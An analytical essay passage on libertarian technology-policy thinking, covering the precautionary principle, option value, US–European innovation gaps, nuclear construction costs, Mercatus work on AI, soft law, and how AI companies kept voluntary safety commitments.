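Thierer borrowed the name of Sunstein's principle in 2016 but changed its conditions. His list of harms that might justify precaution begins with those that are "highly probable", whereas Sunstein designed his principle for cases where nobody knows the probability. If experts cannot tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in ten or one in ten thousand, Sunstein would let the government take reasonable precautions, but on a strict reading of Thierer's list, that uncertainty would be a reason not to.

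The essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb and four co-authors made a more mathematical case for the precautionary principle in a 2014 paper. They distinguished ordinary harm from ruin, from which there is no recovery. They argued that cost-benefit analysis fails for ruin because a small risk builds up with repetition, and the benefits of earlier trials are of little use after ruin. If each trial carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of ruin, a society's chance of surviving a thousand trials is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent.

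They limited the argument to harm that can spread through a whole system. They regarded a nuclear accident as mostly local, and so a matter for ordinary risk management, but wanted strict precaution for genetically modified crops because these could spread through ecosystems. This position is closer to Wildavsky's than it looks, because he wanted the parts of a system to take risks for the sake of the whole, and his rule gives no reason to risk the whole.

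The calculation holds only if people keep running the same risk. If they learn from each trial and the danger halves every time, the total chance of ruin stays below 0.2 percent however many trials they run. The application to crops is also doubtful. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no convincing evidence that foods from engineered crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors could reply that decades of safe meals cannot rule out a rare ecological disaster. But one could say the same of many conventional farming methods, so Taleb and his co-authors need evidence of a plausible route to ruin, not just the possibility of one.

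### When it pays to wait

Economists have a more exact way to think about irreversible choices. In a 1974 article, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when development would be permanent and its value uncertain. Someone who waits can learn more and still build later. Building at once gives up that chance, which has a value now usually called option value. A decision-maker should count its loss against building now, even if they have no special dislike of risk.

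Suppose a company invents a new coating for water pipes. The coating has a 0.9 probability of being safe and yielding benefits of $10 million a year, and a 0.1 probability of being harmful and costing $50 million a year. The period is 30 years, and a dollar counts the same in every year.

| What happens | Release now | Wait one year |
|---|---|---|
| The harm stops when the coating is withdrawn, and waiting reveals the truth | 265 | 261 |
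| The harm cannot be stopped, and waiting reveals the truth | 120 | 261 |
| The harm cannot be stopped, and waiting teaches nothing | 120 | 116 |

Releasing the coating now has an expected benefit of 0.9 × 10 × 30, or 270. If the company can withdraw a harmful coating after a year, the expected loss is 0.1 × 50, or 5, which leaves 265. Waiting a year to learn whether the coating is safe avoids all the harm but gives up one year of benefits, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 × 29, or 261. Immediate release is slightly better here, and remains so as long as the harm is below 90 a year.

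If the coating leaves a permanent poison in the water, the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 × 30, or 150, and the value of releasing it now falls to 120. Waiting to find out whether it is harmful is still worth 261. Waiting is the better choice once the harm exceeds 3 a year, one-thirtieth of the earlier threshold. Even if it took 16 years to find out, waiting would be worth 126.

If the company learns nothing by waiting, it faces the same gamble a year later with one year less of benefits. The coating is worth 4 a year on average, so releasing it a year later is worth 116 over the remaining 29 years, less than releasing it immediately. If the harm exceeds 90 a year, the coating loses money on average, and the best choice is never to release it.

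In the permanent case, a test that catches only 3 percent of harmful coatings is worth a year's delay if it never bans a safe one. False alarms matter more than misses. A test that catches half of the harmful coatings is not worth the delay if it also bans more than about a quarter of the safe ones.

Wildavsky would object that only real use reveals some dangers. The company can still start small, as he recommended when he wrote of sampling the unknown "in small doses". If it coats a tenth of the pipes for a year, causes a tenth of the harm, and learns whether the coating is safe, the plan is worth about 247, far more than coating all the pipes at once. Such a trial works only if the harm stays within it, as it would with a coating that poisons one town but not with an organism that spreads on its own.

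Neither default is right for every technology. The better choice depends on how large the harm might be, whether people can undo it, and whether they can learn enough before full release.

Opponents of early regulation also use option value. In comments on AI policy, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that a hasty rule loses the chance to learn from experience, and that market processes don't remove bad rules the way they remove bad products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly presents legal restraint as a way to let both law and technology evolve. The argument is sound where a rule would be hard to repeal, but much weaker against a rule with an expiry date, which ICLE itself recommends.

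ICLE's model is the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, in which Congress barred most federal rules for the safety of passengers on private spacecraft until there was more experience of flying them. Congress set the limit at eight years but has extended it repeatedly, including a 2024 extension to 2028, so a decision to wait can also be hard to reverse. The law left much other regulation in place. Operators still needed a launch license and had to warn passengers in writing and get their consent. The Federal Aviation Administration also kept its power to protect people on the ground, who had not agreed to the risk.

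## Did light regulation cause the American lead in technology?

Hayek and Wildavsky gave libertarians reasons to expect more invention under light rules. Libertarians mostly cite the internet as evidence that this happened. The United States regulated it lightly and produced Google, Amazon and Facebook, while Europe regulated more and produced little to match them. In his May 2025 testimony, Thierer wrote that Europe had "decimated its digital technology sector with over-regulation". The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* recounts that Vice President JD Vance took the same view at an AI summit that year and told the European Union it was "late to the race".

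### The gap and the usual explanation

Nobody in this debate disputes that American technology companies lead European ones. Many of the figures appear in the work of Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, a critic of the libertarian explanation. Her *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) reports that European companies account for less than 4 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73 percent. Forbes's 2023 list of the twenty largest technology companies included eleven from the United States and three from the EU. In September 2025 Thierer told a House hearing that only two of the 25 largest AI companies are headquartered in Europe, according to R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*.

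Thierer also cites official estimates that the American digital economy had more than $4 trillion of gross output in 2022 and supported 8.9 million jobs. Gross output counts some things twice, because it includes what firms sell to one another as inputs. The sector's contribution to GDP was about $2.6 trillion, which is still enormous but doesn't explain why the industry grew so large.

Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, two law professors whom Bradford answers, offer a more specific explanation. Sites built on users' posts need protection from lawsuits over those posts, and sites funded by targeted advertising need their users' data. American law gave sites ample protection and wide freedom to use data. Zarsky wrote that if the whole world had lived under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon. This is plausible for Facebook but less so for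 Amazon, which began by selling books, and it has little to do with companies that make chips or business software.

### What two regions can show

The comparison between the United States and Europe involves only two cases, which differ in many ways besides internet law. Europe's lack of large platforms may also be partly a cause of its stricter regulation. European politicians had few such companies to protect, so they risked little at home by regulating American ones.

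Bradford's best evidence is the timing. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but Europe produced no comparable company in those years, even though the EU did little to regulate the digital economy before 2010, when the European Commission opened its first antitrust investigation of Google. The dates also fit poorly with the claim that light regulation created the American lead, since Microsoft, Apple and Amazon all started before Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

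She makes the two legal systems look more alike than they were. She compares the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 to Section 230, but the directive protected a host only until it learned of illegal material, whereas American courts usually protected it even after a complaint. The 1995 privacy directive was weaker than its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but it was already binding law. The European laws that critics now complain about most came too late to cause the original gap, but the timing doesn't rule out the milder laws that preceded them as a cause.

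### Bradford's rival causes

Bradford attributes the gap mainly to four other things:

1. **The home market.** An American start-up can sell to a whole continent in one language. A European one faces 24 official languages and 27 national systems of tax and consumer law. In 2015 only 4 percent of the digital services that people in the EU consumed came from across a national border.
2. **Capital.** In the late 1970s the US government relaxed its rules on pension-fund investment, and by some estimates the money going to venture capital rose tenfold in the early 1980s. European pension funds face tighter limits, and start-ups there have relied more on banks, which avoid risky bets.
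3. **Bankruptcy.** European founders who fail often carry their debts for longer, which discourages people from starting risky companies.
4. **Immigration.** A 2018 study found that 55 percent of America's billion-dollar companies had an immigrant founder.

The evidence for these causes is uneven. On bankruptcy, Bradford cites a ranking by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which found that the United States, Canada and Turkey penalize failed entrepreneurs least. But Canada and Turkey have not produced a company comparable to Google. She also cites a study of a Finnish bankruptcy reform that found no effect on entrepreneurship. The home market and capital seem to be stronger explanations, though the evidence for them also comes largely from comparing the same two regions.

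A libertarian can accept most of this list, because limits on pension funds, harsh bankruptcy laws and visa restrictions are all government rules, and Europe's are mostly stricter. On immigration, Thierer (2024) asked Congress for "an openness to new talent and competition" in the same testimony in which he proposed a moratorium on AI rules. California's refusal to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, one of Bradford's minor causes, fits the libertarian view less well because it limits freedom of contract. It probably helped Silicon Valley by letting engineers take their knowledge to new firms.

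Bradford admits that she cannot easily measure how much each cause matters. Yet she concludes that the causal link between strict technology regulation and a weak industry is "a perception, and not a reality", which is more than her evidence supports. She correctly notes that Google and Apple kept innovating despite European fines, but this doesn't show whether regulation kept small European firms from starting, and she concedes that privacy rules burden small firms more than large ones.

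### Draghi's mixed verdict

Mario Draghi blamed both regulation and Europe's wider economic weaknesses in *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report that the president of the European Commission had requested. In *Draghi on Europe*, the payments entrepreneur Patrick Collison quotes the report's statement that nobody has built an EU company worth more than €100 billion from scratch in the past fifty years, while all six American companies worth more than €1 trillion date from that period.

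Some of the report's arguments resemble R Street's. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He complained that many of these laws take a precautionary approach and dictate business practices in advance. He thought the burden favored large companies, often foreign ones, because they could afford to comply.

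He gave at least as much attention to other problems, including that European companies put their research money into mature industries, above all cars, and that universities turn too little of their research into products. He also disputed the common view that a shortage of venture capital holds Europe back, arguing that investors put in less money partly because a company that must expand country by country has weaker prospects. If so, two of Bradford's four causes, the fragmented market and the shortage of capital, overlap.

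Between 2008 and 2021, Europeans founded 147 start-ups that went on to be worth more than $1 billion, and 40 of them moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. European privacy law still applies to companies that move if they serve Europeans, but moving brings them closer to American investors and customers. Funding and market size are therefore probably the main reasons they move, although a company that launches in America first can put off dealing with Europe's rules. Draghi did not estimate what share of the American lead was due to European regulation.

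His point about fragmentation supports an argument Thierer made in testimony in September 2025, that differing state AI rules would deny companies the benefits of scale, much as differing national rules do in Europe. But this argument, like Thierer's rail and medical-device precedents, is a case for uniform rules, which need not be light. Bradford defends the GDPR on the same ground, since companies might otherwise face 27 separate privacy laws.

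### A court ruling on cloud storage

Better evidence comes from a legal change that affected one place and not another. In 2006 the cable company Cablevision announced a video recorder that stored customers' recordings on the company's servers instead of in customers' homes. Television and film companies sued for copyright infringement and won in 2007, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in August 2008. Lawyers saw the ruling as good news for cloud computing, since any company that stored customers' files could have faced the same claims.

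In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies* (2011), the Harvard economist Josh Lerner compared venture investment in 243 cloud companies before and after the ruling. Average quarterly investment in the American companies rose 41 percent, from $131.0 million to $184.7 million. In the EU it rose 27 percent, from $7.0 million to $8.9 million. Lerner estimated that the ruling added between $728 million and $1.3 billion to American investment over two and a half years.

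The raw averages suggest a smaller effect. American investment rose by about $54 million a quarter, or roughly $540 million over the ten quarters, which is less than Lerner's lowest estimate. If it had grown only as fast as investment in Europe, the total would have been about $180 million lower. Lerner mostly analyzed cloud computing's share of all venture investment. That was sensible during a financial crisis, but it makes his estimate depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without the ruling. The European figures are also so small that one or two large deals could change them. A trade group for technology companies paid for the study, and Intellectual Property Watch lists Google and Microsoft among its members.

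A later version, *Lost in the Clouds*, strengthens the design by adding comparisons between regions of the American federal court system and between European countries, since French and German courts had ruled the other way. The effects were again significant. The comparison within the United States is especially useful because companies in Boston and New York are subject to the same federal bankruptcy and immigration laws.

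This is evidence that internet law affects investment, and it counts against Bradford's boldest conclusion. It also creates a difficulty for Thierer, because the ruling removed a threat of lawsuits rather than an ex ante rule. That supports Wildavsky's complaint that fear of being sued can hold back new products much as regulation does. A count of cloud deals also leaves out any losses to film and television companies.

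### Nuclear power as a warning

Libertarians usually cite nuclear power as an example of what heavy regulation can destroy. In the R Street Institute interview quoted earlier, Thierer called it "the ultimate example" and said that precaution had essentially driven it "out of existence". American reactors still generate nearly a fifth of the country's electricity, but he is right that construction collapsed. Nobody in the United States started building a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2013.

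The losses may be large. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close its reactors after 2011 led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly from air pollution from the coal plants that replaced them. Those deaths drew far less attention than the accident at Fukushima. Thierer worries about this kind of unseen harm, although Germany was phasing out nuclear power entirely, not imposing a safety rule.

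The cause of the American collapse is less clear. In 2016 the energy researchers Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, adjusted for inflation and leaving out interest. Trends in four of the countries differed widely:

| Country | Construction began | Cost per unit of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1967–1972 | Nearly tripled |
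| France | 1971–1991 | Rose by 50 to 100 percent |
| Japan | 1970–1980 | Roughly doubled |
| Japan | 1980–2007 | Stayed roughly level |
| South Korea | 1971–2008 | Fell by about half |

All four countries require licenses for reactors, so licensing alone cannot explain why American costs rose so fast. France and South Korea each had a dominant state-owned utility that repeatedly built similar reactors, while many separate utilities in the United States ordered different designs. The Korean figures call for some caution because, as critics of the study pointed out, they had not been independently audited. The study also leaves out interest, which hides much of the cost of delay. In 2012, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts in Korean reactors, so some of the savings may have come from compromising safety.

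Researchers disagree about how much of the rise in American nuclear construction costs to blame on regulation. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, argued in 1990 that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant after inflation, which would make regulation responsible for three-quarters of the final price. In 2020 Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, mostly at MIT, attributed more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. They also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. The two accounts overlap, since new rules may force a builder to hire more engineers and supervisors. No one has a reliable percentage, but regulation probably did raise costs a great deal, especially when new requirements forced crews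 to redo finished work.

For AI, the lesson applies mainly to licensing and has little bearing on laws that only make developers publish a safety plan. A regulator blamed for accidents, but not for the benefits lost to delay, is likely to ask for too much. Delay could hurt an AI developer even more than a utility, because a model can become outdated within months. These are good reasons to give any licensing agency fixed standards and deadlines.

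### AI and the Chinese exception

Europe is as far behind in AI as it was in internet services. According to Draghi's figures, American companies receive 61 percent of the world's funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17 percent and EU companies 6 percent. The EU's AI Act might widen the gap, but it did not create it, since the act came into force only in August 2024 and OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Older privacy rules may have contributed. DeepMind's history suggests that access to money also mattered. The company started in London in 2010, when Britain was still in the EU, and sold itself to Google four years later.

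China is harder to fit into the libertarian account. Jack Ma, a founder of the internet company Alibaba, has credited its success partly to a lack of early internet regulation, and Bradford agrees that China long let its technology companies grow with few constraints. But the government also censored the internet, held platforms liable for what users posted, and blocked Google and Facebook, which left Chinese companies with little American competition.

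Since 2023 Chinese developers have also had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering many generative AI services to the public. That is close to licensing, yet Chinese laboratories now make the best models that anyone can download, some months behind the strongest American ones. Thierer warned in 2024 that if "fear-based policies" hold back American AI, "then China wins", and according to R Street Institute, he stressed the speed of Chinese progress in testimony in April 2025.

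He could answer that Chinese officials mostly check for political content, which may slow engineers less than safety testing would, and that state support makes up for some of the burden. China might also be further along without these checks. But American export controls on advanced chips hold its laboratories back too, so their remaining lag can't be attributed to Chinese regulation alone. Requiring approval before release has not kept China from competing. Whether the United States would lose its lead under a similar requirement depends on what officials tested for and how long they took.

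## Mercatus turns to AI and voluntary standards, 2016–2026

The Mercatus Center entered the AI debate in July 2016, after the Obama White House asked for public comments on how to govern the technology. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Thierer and Castillo (2016) recommended permissionless innovation and opposed academic proposals for a federal agency that would certify AI systems. They pointed out that "artificial intelligence" already covered fraud detection, voice recognition and medical diagnosis, so a rule written for one use could easily hold back another. They also cited an estimate of AI's benefits, $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, from a study that consultants wrote for Facebook.

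Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell expanded the comment into a full paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017). Their most striking example was the driverless car. They cited a Mercatus projection that a 5 percent regulatory delay would lead to 15,500 additional deaths over 31 years, and a 25 percent delay to 112,400 over 40 years. Delay could cause that many deaths, but only if the cars are much safer than human drivers and the extra time does little to improve them.

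They also doubted that a federal auditor could learn much about bias by reading the code of a program that learns from data. In their view, an auditor with access to secret code would be another opaque authority. But they thought more public oversight might be appropriate for software that helps the police or the courts, because the government itself was using it.

They expected most AI to remain "weak and highly specialized" over the next few decades, like a trading program that cannot plan a drive across town. But by 2026 a single general-purpose model could write software, prove theorems and plan a route. They proposed sorting AI by use and reserving strict rules for the few uses that pose serious risks. That works for a driverless car or a music recommender, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know everything its customers will do with it.

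### The program after Thierer

After Thierer left in 2022, newer staff took over the subject. In *Shaping the AI Revolution*, Mittelsteadt (2024) advised federal officials to regulate conduct instead of AI models. He argued that fraud has been illegal for centuries, whereas a rule about today's models may soon be out of date. He developed the brief with Dean Ball, another Mercatus scholar.

Mittelsteadt also wanted the government to become more capable, which is less typical of a libertarian institute. He asked Congress to fund more staff for NIST's database of software vulnerabilities, scholarships for students who would then work for the government, and research on tools to detect AI-generated evidence. He also proposed a public map of which agencies and laws govern which uses of AI. These proposals fill a gap in the 2017 paper, since relying on existing law works only if the government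 has the staff and skill to enforce it.

His case against testing models before release is less convincing. He argued that society discovers a technology's dangers through widespread use, and that no laboratory can certify a model as risk-free. That is true, but a laboratory can still check for a particular danger, such as whether a model helps people break into computers. He also wrote that language models had caused a 1,265 percent increase in targeted phishing in 2023. That figure came from SlashNext, which sells protection against phishing, and it measured the growth in malicious emails after ChatGPT's release, whether or not a model had written them. In his 2013 article on technopanics, Thierer had warned against relying on such companies.

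Most of these writers have since left Mercatus. Ball joined the White House in April 2025, helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and moved in August to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. Cato announced Mittelsteadt's arrival in *New Cybersecurity and AI Scholar Joins Cato* (2025) but now lists him as a former fellow. Jennifer Huddleston, who wrote much of Mercatus's work on voluntary standards with Thierer, also joined Cato. Between Mercatus and Cato, she worked for the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, and NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, according to Silicon Flatirons' profile *Jennifer Huddleston*.

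Mercatus's recent work focuses more on taxes, infrastructure and federal preemption. Marar (2026), in *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks*, praised the Trump administration's proposed legislative framework for AI and asked Congress to add a national privacy law that would override state ones. He also wanted larger tax deductions for data centers and for training workers to use AI, and antitrust cases based on evidence of actual harm. He criticized an earlier bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, for leaving state privacy laws in place, although it would have overridden most of them. He did not discuss voluntary standards, which had been central to the 2017 paper.

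### The theory of soft law

Huddleston (then publishing as Jennifer Skees), Thierer and the Niskanen Center's Ryan Hagemann gave the fullest version of that earlier proposal in *Soft Law for Hard Problems* (Hagemann, Skees and Thierer 2018). They started from the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than law. They concluded that soft law was already the main way the United States governed new technology and would continue to displace formal regulation "for better or worse".

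In conference slides from February 2018, they connected the pacing problem to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. A society can easily change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change. The dilemma could equally support strict early rules, but the three authors preferred early guidance that officials could easily revise, partly because they thought Congress had become too dysfunctional to write good laws in time.

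Their system has four steps:

1. An agency brings together companies, researchers and advocacy groups.
2. These participants negotiate a code of practice, or the agency publishes guidance after hearing from them.
3. Companies follow the code voluntarily, and the agency revises it as the technology changes.
4. If a product still causes harm, courts and agencies apply existing law, such as product liability, recalls and consumer protection.

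Existing law gives the voluntary steps much of their force. Thierer (2020) wrote in *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* that soft law often develops "in the shadow of hard law". A company has more reason to follow a safety code if a jury might later ask why it did not.

The main example in the Mercatus Center's *'Soft Law' Is Eating the World* is federal policy on driverless cars. The Department of Transportation published guidance in 2016, replaced it in 2017 and added to it in 2018, numbering the later documents like software versions. The paper praises the 2018 document for no longer assuming that a vehicle's driver is human. It also acknowledges that Audi was withholding a self-driving feature from American buyers because the rules were unclear, so voluntary guidance had not given the company the certainty it wanted.

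Safety regulators later decided that guidance was not enough, and in 2021 they ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Two years later a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal government and later paid a $1.5 million penalty, which regulators could impose because the reports were compulsory.

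Negotiated codes also depend on all sides staying in the talks. In American Action Forum's *What Policymakers Need to Know About “Soft Law”*, Hagemann argued that open negotiation among companies, officials and civil society makes a voluntary code legitimate. The Commerce Department ran such talks on facial recognition, and in June 2015 nine privacy and consumer groups walked out. They had asked companies to agree that they should get consent before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street, and no company at the talks would accept even that. The department published a code a year later without the groups' support. Thierer and his co-authors listed it among their examples of modern soft law.

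### Federal guidance, the NIST framework and technical standards

In November 2020 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal regulation, issued guidance to agencies on regulating private uses of AI. It listed ten principles, including public participation, fairness, safety and weighing costs against benefits. Before writing a new rule, agencies were to consider whether existing law was enough and whether they could use a milder approach, such as sector-specific guidance, a pilot program or voluntary standards. The office warned agencies against holding AI to an impossibly high standard.

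Abigail Slater, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called the draft principles a clear win for permissionless innovation in The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?* The win had little practical effect. Agencies were supposed to publish plans identifying their legal powers over AI, but Mittelsteadt cites a count showing that only 12 percent did. He blames the change of administration a few weeks later. Still, when federal agencies ignore a White House instruction because they face no penalty, private companies may well treat voluntary guidance the same way.

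The best-known piece of American soft law on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. Congress had ordered the agency to write it, and NIST held workshops and circulated drafts for comment before publishing it. The table applies the framework's four functions to the hiring software from earlier in the report.

| Function | What the vendor might do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Put a named manager in charge of the software's risks and find out which discrimination laws apply. |
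| Map | Write down who will use the rankings, for which jobs, and which applicants could lose out. |
| Measure | Compare how often the software recommends men and women, and test it again after each update. |
| Manage | Fix the largest problems first, and withdraw the product if they cannot be fixed. |

A careful vendor would find this useful, and an employer could ask to see the results before buying. But NIST lets each organization decide how much risk it will accept. A vendor could work through all four functions, find that its software favors men, and sell it anyway without departing from the framework, though it might still lose a discrimination suit. Mittelsteadt noticed that small companies and open-source developers would have trouble following the framework's guidance to understand the laws that apply to their AI, because nobody had a complete list of those laws in 2024.

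NIST added a supplement on generative AI to the framework in July 2024, about twenty months after ChatGPT appeared. That is quick compared with legislation, but a framework that is easy to revise is also easier to change under political pressure. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion. Some states have given the framework legal weight. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defense to some companies that find and fix their own violations while following the NIST supplement.

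Technical standards bodies work more slowly and across borders. Thierer and colleagues had particular hopes for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body with 163 national members in 2017. Committees of experts draft its standards, and the national members vote on them. ISO had issued safety requirements for personal-care robots in 2014. In December 2023 ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Companies can hire an outside auditor to certify that they meet it, so buyers have some evidence beyond the company's word. The auditor checks whether a company has a sound process for handling risk, but does not certify that any particular model is safe.

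### Did companies keep their promises?

The largest American test of voluntary AI commitments began in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased models from theft, report publicly what their models could and could not do, and develop ways to label AI-generated images and sound.

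In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined whether the sixteen companies had done this. They divided each promise into specific actions, looked for public evidence of each one, and gave each company a percentage score. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies scored worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

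A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company may have had excellent security without disclosing it. Silence is more understandable for security than for most of the other promises, since details could help a thief. The scores therefore cannot show how many promises the companies broke. But the public also could not tell whether many of them had been kept, and a company has little reason to keep a promise that nobody can check when doing so becomes expensive.

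In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the safety policies that companies write for their most advanced models, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Most companies had not stated how much risk they would accept or what would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve policies would have scored 52 percent, so impossible criteria do not entirely explain the low scores.

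The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for much stricter AI regulation, published grades from a panel of experts the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human abilities. The institute's politics justify some caution about where it sets the passing grade, but they explain less about the ranking, which broadly matches the common view that a few leading companies do much more than the rest. Voluntary rules are least effective at constraining the companies that do less.

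The record outside AI is also mixed. The American chemical industry started a program called Responsible Care after the 1984 gas disaster in Bhopal, India. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. The program had no outside audits or real penalties at the time. In Penn Law's *Prof. Coglianese assesses environmental soft law as a governance strategy* (2021), Cary Coglianese likewise cautions decision-makers about the limits of voluntary environmental schemes, though he sees their appeal.

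Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* reports that researchers compared AI soft-law programs on more than 100 criteria and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were met. Programs worked better if people saw them as legitimate and if somebody could enforce them indirectly. In stem-cell research, for example, a journal can refuse to publish scientists who ignore the field's guidelines. Few AI companies depend on anyone with that kind of power, although large customers and insurers could acquire it.

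### Promises under competition

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind, partly because it argued that pausing alone would do little good if rivals continued. That reasoning may be correct, and if so it supports binding rules, because only a rule that covers every competitor lets a company pause without giving its rivals an advantage.

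Defenders of soft law reply that a revision can be an improvement, and that a statute would have fixed the ideas of 2023 in law. They have a point about speed. The White House got its first commitments within eight months of ChatGPT's release, whereas the European Union took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Thierer adds that the realistic alternative to soft law is often no governance at all. That defense was strong in 2023, when Congress had passed no major AI safety law. It is weaker where a legislature is ready to act and a voluntary code becomes a reason not to.

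Thierer also replies that consumer-protection law can make voluntary promises binding. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for a certain danger but doesn't, the FTC can charge it with deception. In 2025 the agency acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing had found it to be 53 percent accurate. In 2011 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that settlement.

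Consumer law works best against specific claims about a product. A promise to "invest in" safety is too vague to break easily, and a company that rewrites its policy before acting differently has not necessarily deceived anyone. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, which is why Facebook's large penalty came eight years after the original charges. Consumer law would do more if companies had to publish precise safety policies, but that requirement would itself be a mandate on frontier models.

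### Pressure without due process

Many libertarians worry more that soft law will be too strong. An agency that writes a formal regulation must usually publish a draft, consider public comments and defend the result in court, but it can issue guidance without doing any of this. Huddleston (2019) noted in *Disrupting Deference for Disruptive Technology* that officials had usually asked for comments on their driverless-car guidance only after releasing it. A company may struggle to challenge such guidance because a court can refuse to hear a complaint about a document that is not legally binding.

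Huddleston quotes a federal appeals court that criticized agencies in 2000 for making law this way "without notice and comment, without public participation, and without publication". The Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market group, raises the same doubt in *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation*, asking whether the regulation of new technology can be voluntary at all. A drug company that needs the FDA's approval for its next product will probably follow the agency's "nonbinding" advice on its current one.

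Hagemann, Huddleston and Thierer took this seriously, and in their slides they proposed safeguards against what they called "soft despotism". They wanted the White House office that reviews regulations to review guidance too, agencies to report every year on the guidance they had issued, and judges to defer less to agencies. The Supreme Court partly met the last of these aims in 2024, when it ended Chevron deference, the doctrine that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. But Huddleston had already explained that the doctrine seldom applied to informal guidance, and Thierer titled an essay on the ruling "Why the End of Chevron Deference is Largely Meaningless for AI Policy". The other safeguards would help, but they would take away some of the speed that made soft law attractive.

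Soft law can be too weak in one industry and too strong in another, depending on what the government can do to a company that refuses to comply. In 2023 AI developers needed no federal license and faced few consequences for ignoring a promise to the White House. Soft law has more force when officials can block a product or withhold a contract. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes a June 2026 executive order that created the first federal review framework for frontier models, a nominally voluntary process.

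## What studies of regulation and privacy law found about costs

Libertarians prefer soft law partly because they believe binding rules cost more than people realize. Mercatus researchers have tried to measure that cost for federal regulation as a whole. Economists have also studied one digital law, Europe's GDPR, in unusual detail.

### Counting restrictive words

Mercatus's main tool is RegData, a database that measures federal regulation by counting words and phrases that command or forbid, such as "shall", "must", "may not" and "prohibited". Software searches for them in the Code of Federal Regulations, which holds the federal regulations in force. A second program estimates how likely each part of the Code is to concern a given industry. If a part contains 200 of these terms and has a 60 percent probability of concerning chemical makers, it adds 120 to the chemical industry's score for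 that year.

This is better than counting pages, the usual method before. *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (Goldschlag and Tabarrok, 2018) checked the scores and found them plausible. For example, waste management scores more than ten times as high as courier services, and the banking score jumped after Congress tightened financial regulation in 2010.

But the count treats every restriction alike. A duty to keep a record for a year adds as much to the count as a ban on selling a product without approval. An order that an agency "shall" decide within 30 days also counts as a restriction, although it helps the applicant. The federal scores leave out state law and informal guidance, and they don't show how strictly agencies enforce a rule or what good it does.

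The economists Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto used RegData to estimate how much regulation had slowed economic growth. They studied 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. In their model, an economy grows because existing firms invest in better products and methods and because new firms enter. Regulation can distort both decisions. They estimated how each industry's performance changed with its regulation score, then ran the model again with the scores held at their 1980 levels.

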